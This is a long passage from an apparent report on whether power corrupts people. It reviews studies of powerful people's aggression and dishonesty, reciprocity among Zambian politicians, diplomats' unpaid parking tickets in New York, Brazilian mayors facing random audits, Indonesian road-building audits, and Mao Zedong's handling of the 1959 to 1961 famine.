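People in power can also feel threatened without a rival if they doubt they are up to the job. Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen reported four studies of this in *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (2009). People with power were more aggressive when they felt incompetent in the area where they held power. Two of the studies measured people's power at work, one had participants recall an experience of power, and one assigned power in the laboratory. In two studies, the researchers boosted some participants' sense of self-worth, and the extra aggression disappeared.

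This suggests that the aggression was defensive. When a junior doctor asks a question, a surgeon who is afraid he will notice her mistakes may humiliate him in front of a patient, while a more confident surgeon would answer. The workplace studies cannot rule out that aggressive behavior leads people to doubt themselves, for instance because colleagues avoid them. The experiment that assigned power is better evidence of cause and effect, though a successful large, independent replication would make it more convincing.

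Fear of losing power may also make people greedier. In *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it*, Wisse, Rus and colleagues (2019) propose that leaders who fear losing power try to enjoy its benefits while they still can, especially in a competitive workplace. They tested this in two field studies of leaders' self-serving behaviour. In *Serving the Self From the Seat of Power*, Williams (2014) reviews research from several disciplines and likewise argues that threats help predict when leaders will serve themselves.

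Making power holders secure gives them less reason to lash out at rivals or grab what they can, but also less reason to behave well. Maner's participants took more risks once nobody could remove them, even those who had been careful while they might lose their position. The title of a 2017 paper by Junhan Kim makes a similar claim about ethics, that "the stable powerful are unethical, the unstable powerful are not".

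Job security also may not relieve the kind of fear Fast and Chen studied. They reduced aggression by making people feel better about themselves, which is different from guaranteeing their jobs. A chief executive with a ten-year contract can still worry that her deputy is cleverer than she is.

The threat of removal is most likely to restrain people when removal depends on how they use their power. A manager who will lose her job only if she cheats has a reason to be honest. If she expects to lose it in a merger whatever she does, honesty won't save her job, and she has less reason not to steal from the company. People whose jobs are secure can still be answerable to others. Judges in many countries keep their posts until retirement even if a ruling angers the government, but they have to publish their reasons, and a higher court can overturn their rulings.

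## Zambian politicians who narrowly won or lost office

Most people given power in laboratory experiments had not sought it and held it for about an hour, whereas politicians campaign for office and hold it for years. If politicians behave differently from other people, office may have changed them, or elections may attract and reward a certain kind of person.

Enemark, Gibson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, tried to separate these possibilities in Zambia. They recruited politicians who had narrowly won or lost an earlier election and had them play games that measure reciprocity, the tendency to return favours. They found that holding office made politicians reciprocate more.

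A candidate known for returning favours probably attracts more helpers and more votes, so winners in general might have been more reciprocal before they took office. In close races, this difference should almost disappear. Even if reciprocity rises steadily with vote share, it should not jump between narrow losers and narrow winners unless holding office affects it. Researchers test for such a jump with a regression discontinuity design.

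Differences in opportunity are also a poor explanation, because winners and losers faced the same choices in the games. The result is some of the best evidence that holding real power for a long time changes how people behave, even outside the job.

Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers does not show which part of holding office changes the winners. They get a salary, new contacts and years of practice at making deals, and a person with a steady income may find it easier to be generous in a game. Some of the gap may also come from losing, since a candidate whose supporters deserted her just before the vote may trust people less afterwards. Studies like this can use only close races in which researchers can find both candidates afterwards, so their estimates are often imprecise.

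### Favours, honest and corrupt

Researchers often measure reciprocity with a trust game. Suppose one player sends 10 kwacha to another, the researcher triples it, and the second player decides how much of the 30, if any, to send back. If the second player returns 15, both players end up better off than if the first had sent nothing.

Returning favours can help or harm a town. If a councillor supports a colleague's clinic because he supported her road last year, both places get something they need. If she gives the road contract to a builder who paid for her campaign posters, she is also returning a favour, but taxpayers who had no part in the deal pay for it. The builder usually can't take her to court if she keeps his money and hires someone else. Corrupt deals therefore depend on reciprocity more than honest deals do, because honest deals can be backed by contracts.

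In *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues had citizens and actual local leaders in northern Mozambique play a game in which citizens could send bribes. Citizens sent bribes to leaders whom the researchers had observed taking community money, and these leaders were likely to repay them. Vote buying works in a similar way, because a candidate who hands out money before a secret ballot has to hope that voters feel obliged to vote for them. In *When Money Can't Buy Political Love*, Burbidge, Cheeseman and Panin (2025) point out that people who exchange favours elsewhere may still reject vote buying as illegitimate.

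Fong (2023), in *The Preference for Reciprocity in Congress*, found that American legislators still repaid past favours just before they left politics, when nobody could reward them any more. This suggests that they don't return favours only because they expect something later. Their gratitude also seemed to be to a particular person, because legislators voted with their party less often once the leader who had given them their committee seats left office. Fong concludes that they feel the same obligation to repay kindness as most people do.

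The Zambian study is evidence that power changes people, but not that it corrupts them. Winners didn't need a bribe to reciprocate more in the games, and a politician who keeps her word to colleagues is not corrupt. Whether a stronger sense of obligation does harm depends on who does her favours.

### Are dominant people more dishonest?

Selection could still explain much of the misconduct among powerful people, and Kim and Guinote (2021) argue in *Cheating at the Top* that it does. They measured dominance, or forcefulness, in five studies with 1,366 people, using a questionnaire with statements such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way".

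The table shows how strongly dominance and power correlated with dishonesty in each study. Zero means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Participants | Source of power | Measure of dishonesty | Dominance | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 students | None | Reporting high dice throws | 0.26 | – |
| 179 employees | Job | Lying about a virtual dice throw | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 141 students | Assigned role | Excusing dubious conduct | 0.22 | −0.15 |
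| 178 working adults | Recalled power | Claiming to have solved impossible puzzles | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 664 adults (500 for power) | Job | Breaking Covid-19 rules | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Dominance predicted dishonesty more consistently than power did, partly because Kim and Guinote measured dominance with the same questionnaire every time. Power meant supervising people in two studies, managing an imaginary art gallery in another and writing about a memory in a fourth, and these could easily have different effects.

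The second study is the main test of whether dominance explains why powerful people are more dishonest. Employees rolled a virtual die five times and needed a total of at least 14 to qualify for a well-paid extra study. The researchers had fixed the total at 12, so anyone who claimed 14 or more was lying. The published correlation implies that 30 of the 65 employees with power (46 percent) lied, compared with 33 of the other 114 (29 percent).

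Kim and Guinote then re-estimated the link between power and lying, adjusting for dominance and felt prestige. The coefficient for power fell from 0.36 to 0.30. Chance alone would produce a link as strong as the original about 3 times in 100, and one as strong as the adjusted link about 8 times in 100. The second figure is above the usual limit of 5, so the link was no longer statistically significant. They took this as support for selection.

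This is weak evidence, because about five sixths of the link remained. The coefficient fell by only 0.06, while its standard error (the margin of uncertainty around it) was about 0.17. A change that small can still move a result from significant to non-significant.

Dominance could hardly have explained more of the gap in lying than it did, because employees with power were only about 0.3 standard deviations more dominant than the others. Given how strongly dominance predicted lying, that difference should raise the share of liars by about 3 percentage points, but the actual gap was 17 points. Something else about these people or their jobs must account for most of the gap, unless it was largely due to chance.

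In the study of Covid-19 rules, the coefficient for power likewise fell only from 0.12 to 0.10 when Kim and Guinote added dominance and prestige. In both studies, they measured dominance after people had obtained their jobs. A supervisor can truthfully agree that others know it is better to let her have her way, because she writes their appraisals. If her job made her more dominant, adjusting for dominance removes part of the effect of power and leads researchers to mistake it for selection. Kim and Guinote also cite a study of the British civil service in which managers were more dominant than the general public, and senior managers most of all, but their jobs could have made them more dominant too.

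Their two experiments with random assignment are more convincing. In one, students completed the dominance questionnaire a week before learning whether they would be the manager or the assistant at an art gallery. The researchers said that a leadership test had decided the roles, but assigned them at random. The managers' evaluations of their assistants determined the size of the assistants' prize vouchers. The managers were, if anything, less inclined to excuse dubious conduct. In the other experiment, people who recalled having power reported feeling far more powerful, but this made no significant difference to how many puzzles they falsely claimed to have solved.

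So power did not make these people more dishonest, which means selection may explain more of the dishonesty among powerful people. The gallery result also conflicts with Lammers and colleagues' idea that people who believe they deserve power judge themselves more leniently. However, the students only rated statements, such as whether it is appropriate to take shortcuts that hurt nobody. Kim and Guinote had dropped a plan to measure actual lying in the laboratory after students in a pretest hardly ever lied on university premises.

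### Who wants a government job?

Selection can begin when people choose careers, long before anyone is promoted. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) gave students in India a dice game in which they could cheat. Students who cheated were more likely to want a government job, while those who were more generous to others were less likely to want one.

According to The Crimson's *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013), which reported on an earlier version of Hanna and Wang's study, students who cheated were 6.3 percent more likely to want government work. Hanna and Wang also gave the dice game to nurses in public service, and those who reported above-average scores were 7.1 percent more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. These figures are modest, but some people with high scores were just lucky, so the real links with cheating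 are probably stronger.

The results for the nurses are important because they show that cheating at dice can predict misconduct at work. By contrast, neither a game openly about corruption nor questions about students' attitudes reliably predicted which students wanted government jobs. Choosing the most able applicants would not have helped either, because they were about as prone to corruption as the rest.

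Wang told The Crimson that the findings do not necessarily apply outside India, and in Denmark the pattern was the reverse. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) found in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* that the more honest students wanted to enter public service, while the dishonest ones cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs. Harmon told CPH Post that the gap was 10 percentage points (*Finance sector attracts dishonest students, study finds*, 2019).

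Together, the two studies suggest that public service attracts dishonest people more in some places than in others, probably depending on what they expect to gain. Where officials can take bribes or skip work without losing pay, a government job is worth more to people willing to do so. Without those opportunities, they can earn more in other jobs. Olsen, another of the Danish researchers, argues that this helps both corruption and honesty persist in a country, since each new generation of officials resembles the last.

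If so, opportunity and selection are largely compatible explanations. An audit that stops a mayor from favouring her brother may also discourage the next dishonest candidate from running. But both studies mostly asked students what jobs they wanted, and wanting a government job is different from wanting power, since a Danish librarian, for example, has a government job but little control over anyone.

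### Getting power is different from wanting it

Dishonest people may want power but fail to get it. In 2020, Cameron Anderson, one of the psychologists behind the approach-inhibition theory, and his colleagues reported that disagreeable people, who tend to be selfish and combative, were no more likely than others to have gained power at work. They had measured personality before the participants started their careers, so power could not have caused the traits.

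This counts against the common belief that ruthless people rise fastest, but it contradicts Kim and Guinote less than it seems to. A dominant person who speaks up and takes charge may also be pleasant to work with, while someone who is merely selfish may get his way in a few meetings and then find that nobody wants to work for him.

How people use power depends heavily on how an organisation or a country hands it out. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior* describes an experiment in which participants could gain the power to divide money by reporting false numbers, which put dishonest people in charge. Those who lied to get power offered others less when the other player couldn't refuse, but they became more generous when the other player could reject the offer and so cancel the deal.

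Voters can also choose selfish people deliberately. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes a laboratory game in which groups elected representatives to decide how much to contribute to a common cause. After the first round, the representatives whom voters re-elected had contributed less than those they voted out. A representative who contributes little can make other groups contribute more, so her own voters may see her selfishness as loyalty. The pattern was weaker after the second round. Most fair-minded players voted for fair representatives, so what voters wanted depended partly on how fair-minded they were.

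### Does power reveal character?

Another view is that power makes people more like themselves. Consistent with this, Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) found that power made some people more altruistic and others more self-serving. Work by DeCelles and three colleagues (2012) also fits this view. Kim and Guinote summarise it as showing that power amplifies people's existing moral awareness.

This idea combines selection and change. On this view, power brings out traits people already had, and those traits determine how they behave. In Bendahan and colleagues' model, people would differ in *c*, their discomfort about taking too much, and power would widen the differences, lowering *c* for some leaders and perhaps raising it for others.

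Grigorios Lamprinakos and colleagues tested a related idea in two experiments published in 2024, which Lamprinakos describes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They asked students to list either positive or negative thoughts about cheating, then to recall having high or low power. Recalling high power increased the stated intention to cheat on a partner among students who had listed positive thoughts and reduced it among those who had listed negative ones.

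The second experiment measured actual cheating. Online workers earned $0.70 for taking part and could win up to $4 more based on how many problems they said they had solved. Recalling power led people to exaggerate more if they had just thought of good things about cheating, and less if they had thought of bad things. Lamprinakos and colleagues conclude that power makes people more confident in whatever they are already thinking.

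These experiments asked participants to recall having power, so they need replication. They also don't show that power reveals character, since the researchers randomly assigned who would think well of cheating. If a short writing exercise can determine whether power makes people more or less honest, power may amplify a passing mood or the last piece of advice someone heard as easily as a lifelong trait. A minister surrounded by people who joke about expenses might then behave worse than her character would suggest.

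If power reveals dominant people's dishonesty, dominance should predict dishonesty more strongly among people with power. Kim and Guinote found no sign of this in three studies. In the study of Covid-19 rules, dominance did predict rule-breaking among people who supervised others and not among those who didn't, but the difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance. Kim and Guinote suggest that dominant people behave much the same with or without formal power because they are used to getting their way. Bendahan and colleagues likewise found no sign that honest leaders reacted differently to added power.

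If power brings out traits that people otherwise keep in check, a spotless record in a junior post is weak evidence of how someone will behave in a senior one. An organisation could learn more by first giving candidates for leadership a small amount of real power, such as a budget and two staff, and then asking the staff how each candidate behaved.

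## Diplomats immune from parking fines and Brazilian mayors facing audits

If powerful people misbehave mainly because nobody can stop them, they should behave better soon after somebody starts checking. Researchers have tested this on diplomats in New York, whom the city could not force to pay parking fines until 2002, and on Brazilian mayors, whose towns the federal government selects for audits by public lottery.

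### Unpaid tickets in Manhattan

Diplomats at the United Nations and their families have immunity from prosecution and lawsuits in the United States, which protects them from mistreatment by a hostile host country. New York could ticket diplomats' cars but had no way to collect the fines. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets worth over $18 million.

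Immunity from parking fines is a small power, but it fits this report's definition. About 43 percent of the diplomats' tickets were for stopping in a loading zone, which usually meant blocking someone's driveway or business entrance. A shopkeeper who blocked a diplomat's driveway would have had to pay the fine.

For *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), Fisman and Miguel obtained the city's records of every ticket that diplomats left unpaid for at least 100 days. They compared each country's total with the number of diplomats at its mission. The table shows ten of the 149 countries.

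| Country | Diplomats in 1998 | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, 1997–2002 | The same, 2002–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 9 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 24 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 6 | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 25 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 16 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Kenya | 17 | 7.8 | 0.04 |
| France | 29 | 6.2 | 0.14 |
| Germany | 52 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Sweden | 19 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

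The median mission, Kenya's, left about eight tickets per diplomat unpaid each year. The ten worst missions had about 5 percent of the diplomats but 37 percent of the unpaid tickets. Twenty-two countries had rates that round to zero. Britain was one of them, and its 31 diplomats together left at most about seven tickets unpaid in five years.

Some of the clean records are misleading. Diplomats from Turkey and Oman often parked illegally but paid their fines, although paying fines that nobody could force them to pay also shows restraint. The smallest missions may have needed only the two legal parking spaces that each country gets at the UN.

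Opportunity alone cannot explain these differences. The diplomats all had the same immunity, and 87 percent of the missions were within a mile of the UN, so parking was about equally scarce for everyone. If people always took whatever they could get away with, the British would have had about as many unpaid tickets as the Egyptians.

Diplomats from countries that experts and investors rate as corrupt tended to leave more tickets unpaid. The simple correlation was weak, at 0.18, and Kuwait had the worst record despite a fairly good rating. But after adjusting for mission size, Fisman and Miguel estimated that a country with Norway's rating would have about 80 percent fewer unpaid tickets than one with Nigeria's. Differences in national income did not explain this. The pattern also held for tickets issued late at night and well away from the UN, when few diplomats would have been working.

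In terms of Bendahan and colleagues' model, these diplomats seem to have brought different norms (*n*) and different degrees of discomfort (*c*) from home. But they may also have worried about their superiors, since a Swedish diplomat with 200 unpaid tickets might have had to explain them in Stockholm.

Fisman and Miguel found little sign of such pressure. They searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories on the subject over eight years. Diplomats who collected tickets early in their posting did not leave New York sooner, and a former city commissioner told them that missions rarely, if ever, punished anyone for parking tickets. This evidence is not conclusive, since diplomats who feared punishment would have avoided getting tickets. Governments also choose whom they send to New York, and some may choose less honest people than others.

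The records offer weak evidence that impunity weakens restraint over time. Diplomats left more tickets unpaid the longer they had been in New York. Doubling their time there went with about 6 percent more unpaid tickets. The paper describes this as an increase of 8.4 percent per month, but its regression uses the logarithm of months. The increase was proportionally steeper for diplomats from less corrupt countries, though they started with almost no unpaid tickets. Diplomats may have become less considerate, or they may just have learned that nothing would happen to them.

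### Taking away the plates

In the autumn of 2002, the State Department allowed New York to take the diplomatic plates off cars with three or more unpaid tickets, and the city did this to vehicles from 30 countries as a warning. Unpaid tickets fell by about 98 percent. Kuwait's diplomats went from nearly five unpaid tickets each per week to about one each every seven years.

Something else might have caused part of the fall, since tickets had already dropped once after the attacks of September 2001. But the drop in late 2002 was much larger and came just as the city began to take plates. Fisman and Miguel's estimates still implied a fall of about 97 percent when they counted paid tickets as well, which suggests that diplomats parked illegally less often rather than merely starting to pay.

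The fall was too quick to reflect a change in the diplomats' character, and it was proportionally about the same for corrupt and honest countries. Even the diplomats with the worst records could park legally, or do without parking, once they had a reason to.

Illegal parking is unusually easy to police, though, because it happens on a public street and the car has a number plate. A mayor who steals from a school budget leaves much less obvious evidence.

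### How auditors in Brazil found stolen money

In May 2003 the Brazilian government began to audit how towns spent federal money. Officials draw the towns at random alongside the national lottery in Brasília, in front of journalists and political party representatives. Ten to fifteen auditors then spend a week or two in each town, where they go through the accounts, check that the roads and schools listed there exist, and ask residents for complaints.

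Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the reports on 496 towns from the first eleven lotteries. They counted three kinds of irregularity as corruption:

- the town had rigged a tender to favour a friendly firm, and the public never got what it paid for
- the town had paid more than the market price
- money had disappeared from the town's accounts, or had paid for goods that never arrived.

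They added up the sums involved and divided them by the total that the auditors had examined.

The town of Itapetinga, for example, received $110,000 for school lunches in 2002 and 2003. In 12 of its 16 tenders, only one firm made a bid. The town had announced each tender an hour before the deadline, and the only firm that managed to bid in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

Because a lottery chose the towns, these figures do not depend on which mayors reporters had noticed. They are still incomplete, because auditors gave no amount for about one in nine cases of tender fraud or diverted money, and Ferraz and Finan had to count those as zero. Even so, 79 percent of the towns had at least one case of corruption.

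### Mayors in their last term

Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row. A first-term mayor who steals may lose the next election. A second term removes that threat for most mayors, because they cannot run again immediately and few come back after sitting out a term or try for higher office. Of the second-term mayors in office from 2001 to 2004, only 12 percent won the job again in 2008.

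In the 270 towns with first-term mayors, the auditors linked 5.5 percent of the money they examined to corruption. In the 206 towns with second-term mayors, they linked 7.4 percent. Ferraz and Finan describe this as 27 percent less corruption among first-term mayors, who could run again.

The average town received about R$5.5 million from the federal government. At these rates, corruption would cost that town R$302,500 under a first-term mayor and R$407,000 under a second-term mayor, a difference of R$104,500. When Ferraz and Finan adjusted for differences between the towns and between the mayors, the gap grew from 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points, which would be about R$150,000 for the same town.

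Towns that re-elect their mayors may differ from other towns in ways that no adjustment captures. Voters in some places may tolerate theft if the mayor finds jobs for their relatives. Ferraz and Finan therefore also compared mayors who barely won re-election with newcomers who barely beat a sitting mayor, using data from the 328 towns where the sitting mayor had run again in 2000. The estimated gap was between 2.8 and 4.7 points, depending on the method. These estimates are imprecise, and the smallest could easily be due to chance, but they don't suggest that differences between towns had created the original gap.

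### Experience and ability as rival explanations

Close elections make the towns comparable, but the mayors still differ. A mayor who wins a second term has had four years to learn which auditors are lazy and which builders will pay a kickback. Someone who wins twice may also be a more capable politician than the average first-term mayor, and the same ability may make them better at stealing.

Ferraz and Finan tested whether ability explains the gap by comparing second-term mayors with only those first-term mayors who were re-elected in 2004, and so had also shown they could win twice. The gap was 4.0 points. This comparison is slightly unfair because the audits had made it harder for corrupt mayors to win in 2004, so the winners were probably more honest than usual. When Ferraz and Finan instead used first-term mayors whose background suggested they would be re-elected, the gap was 3.4 points.

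Ferraz and Finan used a similar test for experience. Some first-term mayors had been mayor in the 1990s, so they already knew how to run a town. Second-term mayors still stole 3.8 points more than these returning mayors. The returning mayors may have lost their contacts while out of office, so a second comparison also included first-term mayors who had recently served on the town council. The gap was then 2.7 points, as in the full sample, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 11 times in 100.

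First-term mayors with a political past stole slightly less than newcomers, though the difference was well within what chance could produce. If years in office gradually made politicians feel entitled to public money, the experienced mayors should have stolen more. This result does not rule out a change over eight unbroken years as mayor, but it makes the loss of accountability a better explanation of what happens in the second term.

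In the year of the 2004 election, first-term mayors were also 14 percentage points more likely than second-term mayors to obtain a federal grant for public works such as roads and clinics. Second-term mayors had more experience, which had given them the advantage in the first year of the term. Mayors who needed votes apparently tried harder as the election approached.

Ferraz and Finan found no difference between first- and second-term mayors in mismanagement, such as badly stored medicine or school lunches past their expiry date. They argue that voters rarely notice mismanagement, so elections do not discourage it, whereas if experience explained the difference in corruption, second-term mayors should have committed more violations of every kind. The claim about experience is weak, because a mayor can learn to rig a tender without getting worse at storing medicine.

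The gap between the first and second terms was about 9 percentage points in towns without local media, but small in towns with local media or a public prosecutor. This result is harder to interpret, because voters can punish only the thefts they hear about, so local media might be expected to widen the gap. Newspapers and prosecutors probably also restrain mayors who no longer need votes.

If power corrupts people slowly, a term limit helps by removing officials before they have held office too long, but it also means they don't face reelection in their last term.

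### Voters, prosecutors and a second visit from the auditors

The lottery also decided which towns learned about their mayor's conduct before the 2004 election and which learned only afterwards. Ferraz and Finan compared the two groups in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2006; journal version 2008) and found that publishing the audit results significantly affected how often corrupt mayors won re-election. According to one version of the abstract, quoted in DemocracySpot's *Does access to information enhance accountability?*, audits made sitting mayors about 20 percent less likely to win, and the effect was larger in towns with a radio station.

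By February 2015 the government had held 40 lotteries, and 272 towns had been drawn more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used these repeat audits to test whether an audit has a lasting effect. In each lottery, they compared towns that auditors had visited before with towns receiving their first visit. The towns with an earlier audit had 7.9 percent fewer corrupt acts but nearly the same amount of mismanagement.

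Avis and colleagues think that old audits deterred mayors because mayors judged the risk of another audit from experience, their own or their neighbours'. Mayors could not know the actual risk, because the government held seven lotteries in some years and only one in others. A past audit does not raise a town's chance of being drawn again, and it even excludes the town from the next few lotteries. Each additional audit of a neighbouring town reduced corruption by about 7.5 percent in towns with a local AM radio station, but made no difference in towns without local media.

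They also repeat a story from a political activist's blog. In 2010 the federal police arrested the mayor of Satubinha after auditors found that he had diverted money from more than 23 contracts. When the radio announced the arrest, people saw the mayor of nearby São Bento leaving in a small plane.

An audit can reduce later corruption by making mayors fear prosecutors, making them fear voters, or helping voters replace a dishonest mayor with an honest one. Avis and colleagues estimated the size of each effect with a statistical model. They attribute about 72 percent of the reduction to fear of legal and other consequences outside elections, 28 percent to fear of voters, and less than 1 percent to better mayors.

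These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but a simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Some mayors were audited twice in a single term, and corruption in their towns was 12.7 percent lower than in towns without an earlier audit. Voters had no chance to replace these mayors between audits, so the mayors themselves must have become more careful. Second-term mayors responded about as much as first-term mayors, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. The mayors also had good reason to fear legal action, because an audit made a later police operation or conviction about 20 percent more likely.

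Voters had rarely had the chance to use an audit to decide whether to keep a mayor, so the tiny share for better mayors does not mean that voters are bad at choosing. Only about 3 percent of the mayors in the sample were in a second term after an audit in their first. In that small group, the model's estimate of the reduction in corruption from selection was 2.4 percent.

The same researchers found a large effect of re-election in 2011 and a modest one here, but they were measuring different things. In 2011 they compared mayors who could run again with mayors who could not, while in the later study they examined why an audit makes mayors more careful than they already were. A first-term mayor may already be avoiding the thefts that voters would notice, in which case an audit mainly adds the fear of prosecution.

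Avis and colleagues also considered whether mayors had simply learned to hide their thefts. They found no shift from one type of corruption to another, and no shift in spending towards areas where theft is harder to detect. This makes hiding less likely, though a perfectly hidden theft would not appear in any audit.

The financial benefit is less certain than the percentages suggest. Avis and colleagues estimate that an earlier audit saved the average town R$355,000 a year. They assume that 30 percent of R$15 million in federal money is diverted, and take 7.9 percent of that amount. But the 7.9 percent is the reduction in the number of corrupt acts, and the sums stolen may not have fallen in proportion. The 30 percent is also about five times the share that Ferraz and Finan found in the earlier audits. At that share, the saving would be about R$75,000.

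Avis and colleagues discuss two other studies that help show when audits work. In 2009 the Brazilian government told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them a year later. According to Zamboni and Litschig, this warning reduced the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20 percent. In Puerto Rico, where politicians could anticipate the audits, Bobonis and colleagues found that reports released shortly before an election reduced corruption, but that the improvement faded by later rounds of audits. Politicians who can predict an audit may only need to behave well until it is over.

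### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared government audits with monitoring by residents in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Sending auditors from the capital is expensive, and residents might seem better placed to notice that a road is too thin. Olken randomly chose some villages for a guaranteed audit, up from the usual 4 percent chance. In some villages, he also encouraged residents to help monitor the project.

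Independent engineers estimated what each road had really cost, and Olken counted the difference between their estimate and the official figure as missing money. Guaranteed audits cut the missing share of spending by eight percentage points. According to Avis and colleagues, about 24 percent of the money had been going missing, so the audits prevented about a third of the losses.

Villagers' monitoring had little effect on average. It reduced the theft of wages but not of materials, which made up three quarters of the spending. Olken suggests that villagers may have left the monitoring to one another. A labourer who doesn't get her wages knows it at once and has a strong reason to complain. If someone steals a truckload of gravel, each villager loses very little, and whoever complains at the meeting has to face an angry village head for everyone else's benefit.

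Spreading a loss thinly, which may have eased the consciences of the student leaders in Switzerland, can therefore also weaken the victims' resistance. An auditor whose job is to look for missing gravel has a reason to look even when each victim has lost little.

But auditors may also discourage villagers from paying attention. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, a draft paper that shares Olken's main title, reanalyzed his experiment, separating villages with a guaranteed audit from the rest. Villagers' participation substantially reduced missing money, but only where no audit was planned. If this holds up, Olken's average understates what villagers can do without auditors, and adding a second set of monitors to a project may achieve less than the first set did.

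## Mao Zedong and the famine of 1959 to 1961

Mao Zedong, who led the Chinese Communist Party from the 1940s until his death in 1976, had almost nobody to answer to, unlike Brazilian mayors, who face auditors, prosecutors and voters. In the late 1950s a committee of about seven men made nearly every decision about grain for more than 600 million people. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) reports that Mao cut the committee's meetings from twice a week to six times a year. In 1958 he launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years, which led to the deadliest famine in history.

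### Harvests that existed on paper

In August 1958 party leaders set a grain target of 350 million tons for that year and 500 million for the next. The 1958 harvest was about 200 million. The leaders also moved millions of farm workers into making iron and steel, and pushed peasants into communes, which stored all the grain and fed people in shared kitchens.

Local officials had good reason to report record crops. The party had purged many of their colleagues as "rightists" in 1957, and reporting a modest harvest could look like a lack of faith in the Leap. The head of the national statistics bureau reportedly said in 1958 that his staff supplied whatever figures their superiors wanted.

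Mao questioned some of his officials' promises. In one speech, he recalled that Zeng Xisheng, the party leader of Anhui province, had shown him maps of river networks to convince him that hard work could transform the countryside in three years. Mao thought this might be possible in rural areas but doubted it for the whole country. Yet he also thought China might be making 30 to 40 million tons of steel a year by then, roughly three to four times the 1958 target.

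The state collected grain each autumn, but planners set the quotas at the beginning of the year. Suppose a commune of 10,000 people normally harvests 3,000 tons, and the state takes a quarter of the harvest it expects. Each person needs 200 kg of grain a year to stay healthy, and below 150 kg people begin to die. The commune's leaders either report the truth or claim 5,000 tons, and the next harvest is either normal or 15 percent smaller, as China's was in 1959.

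| Reported harvest | Next real harvest | State takes | Left per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tons (true) | 3,000 tons | 750 tons | 225 kg |
| 3,000 tons (true) | 2,550 tons | 750 tons | 180 kg |
| 5,000 tons (false) | 3,000 tons | 1,250 tons | 175 kg |
| 5,000 tons (false) | 2,550 tons | 1,250 tons | 130 kg |

Either the lie or the bad harvest alone would leave people hungry, but together they cause a famine. If collectors had taken a quarter of the real harvest, each person would have had 191 kg. The commune's leaders could still ask for a lower quota, but only by admitting that they had lied. A superior who believes the 5,000-ton figure will conclude that the peasants are hiding nearly half the grain.

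### What Mao knew before Lushan

Reports of hunger reached the party's leaders early. On 25 April 1958, the party's central office circulated a summary of telephone reports of food shortages in 16 provinces and regions and 795 deaths in Gansu. The political scientist Thomas Bernstein describes the summary in a 2013 review of Zhou Xun's *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a collection of party documents. In October 1958, Mao expressed concern that 40,000 people had starved to death in Yunnan.

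Bernstein (2006) recounts in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* that Mao went further in late autumn. He condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, and recognised that officials did this largely because they feared being called rightists. He demanded improvements but would not give up the Leap.

At a party meeting in Shanghai in March 1959, Mao called for a relentless effort to collect more grain. He said that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the crop. In 1957 he had warned officials not to repeat "Stalin's mistake" of taking so much that peasants turned against the government.

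In one record of the Shanghai meeting, Mao also recommends that "half the people die" if this leaves enough food for everyone else. Some scholars believe he was accepting mass death. Bernstein thinks he was exaggerating for effect, because soon afterwards Mao was worrying about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. Just before this remark, Mao had also said that distributing resources evenly would ruin the Leap. Another version of his remarks at the meeting, the Wilson Center's *The Chairman's Interjections during Comrade Bo Yibo's Report on Industrial Production* (1959), comes from a discussion of industry. If he was talking about spreading materials over too many projects, the starving people may have been a metaphor.

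Other people could still take Mao literally. Shortly after the meeting, a poster in Shandong claimed that he had ordered half the population to starve.

### Peng Dehuai's letter

In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort. Li Rui, one of Mao's secretaries, remembers an upbeat start. In *No Dissent*, Li (1999) writes that he expected the Central Committee to correct the Leap's radical policies.

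On 14 July the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao a private letter about the Leap's shortcomings. Mao circulated the letter (Peng, 1959) among the other leaders. In his reply of 23 July, *Speech At The Lushan Conference*, Mao (1959) advised comrades who wanted to hear only good things to listen to bad things too. But the party then condemned Peng and his supporters as an anti-party group and removed Peng from his posts.

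Mao treated disagreement as a personal defect in his critics. On 2 August, Mao (1959) told one of them, apparently Peng's ally Zhang Wentian, "you have relapsed into your old illness", and compared the illness to malaria. By September Peng was apologising for his "bourgeois world outlook". In a letter that Mao (1959) forwarded with a note, Peng thanked Mao for his "patience in educating and helping me".

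Peng was the only senior leader known to have warned of a possible famine. Most of the deaths came later, and Meng and colleagues think that if the other leaders had believed him in July, they could have lowered that autumn's quotas and saved lives.

### The second campaign

Mao revived the Great Leap Forward and began a new campaign against rightists, which he promoted into the spring of 1960. The grain harvest fell sharply in 1959, but the state seized 39.7 percent of it, a record. Even after returning some grain to the villages, the state kept 28 percent of the harvest.

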